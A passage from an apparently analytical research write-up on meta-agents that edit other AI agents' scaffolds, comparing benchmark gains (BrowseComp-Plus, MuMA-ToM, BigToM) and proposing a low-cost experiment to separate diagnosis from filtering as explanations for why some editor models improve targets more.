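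How much a search improves the score depends largely on whether the seed has a fault that ruins many tasks. Sol's scaffold raised the average score by 12.5 points on five benchmarks that Sol hadn't used in its search. Nearly all of this gain came from BrowseComp-Plus, a set of research questions about a fixed collection of web pages, where the score rose from 34 to 90. The seed had crashed on 65 of those 100 questions because a search of the pages returned more text than the model could take in. On the other four benchmarks, the scaffold added an average of 1.6 points, which could be chance.

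So controlled evidence supports the claim that room for improvement affects total gains, as long as a scaffold can make use of it. A low score by itself doesn't predict a large gain. DeepSeek had the lowest starting score in GDPevo and gained the least. Zhang, Xu and colleagues found no significant link between starting accuracy and gain across six sizes of Qwen3. GPT-4.1 mini got 40% of the GPQA science questions wrong, yet even running four times the usual number of tests didn't improve its results.

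Siegel (2026) summarizes VeRO for its publisher, Scale, in *Agents Can Now Improve Other Agents*, and concludes that meta-agents can improve how a target agent interacts with the world but not how it thinks. This conclusion fits VeRO's five benchmarks well but is too sweeping as a general rule, since GPT-5.5 got around GPT-5.4-mini's poor reasoning about beliefs by doing the reasoning in code.

Too little room to improve could explain why a premium is missing, but having plenty of room doesn't explain why one is large. GPT-5.4-mini had about the same room to improve on MuMA-ToM and BigToM, yet the premium was 38 points on MuMA-ToM and 2 on BigToM.

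### An affordable test

Luna would be a good model for testing the diagnosis and filtering explanations together. It has room to improve, as Codex showed, and it went wrong because of a bad diagnosis that no filter caught. Researchers could keep Luna as the target agent and have either Luna or Sol edit its scaffold, with and without a check that each new version scores at least as well as the last. Filtering would be the main explanation if the check brought the results of Luna's edits close to those of Sol's, while diagnosis would be the main explanation if Sol stayed well ahead even with the check.

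Xu has run one of these four searches. Based on the costs in the paper, the other three would cost about $400, including the held-out tests but not the extra runs for the score check. Solving the training tasks with Luna cost $42, and Sol's five editing sessions cost between $14 and $27 per search. One search might give a misleading result, as Luna's may have, so each combination would need several searches. Even then, the experiment would probably cost less than one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench.
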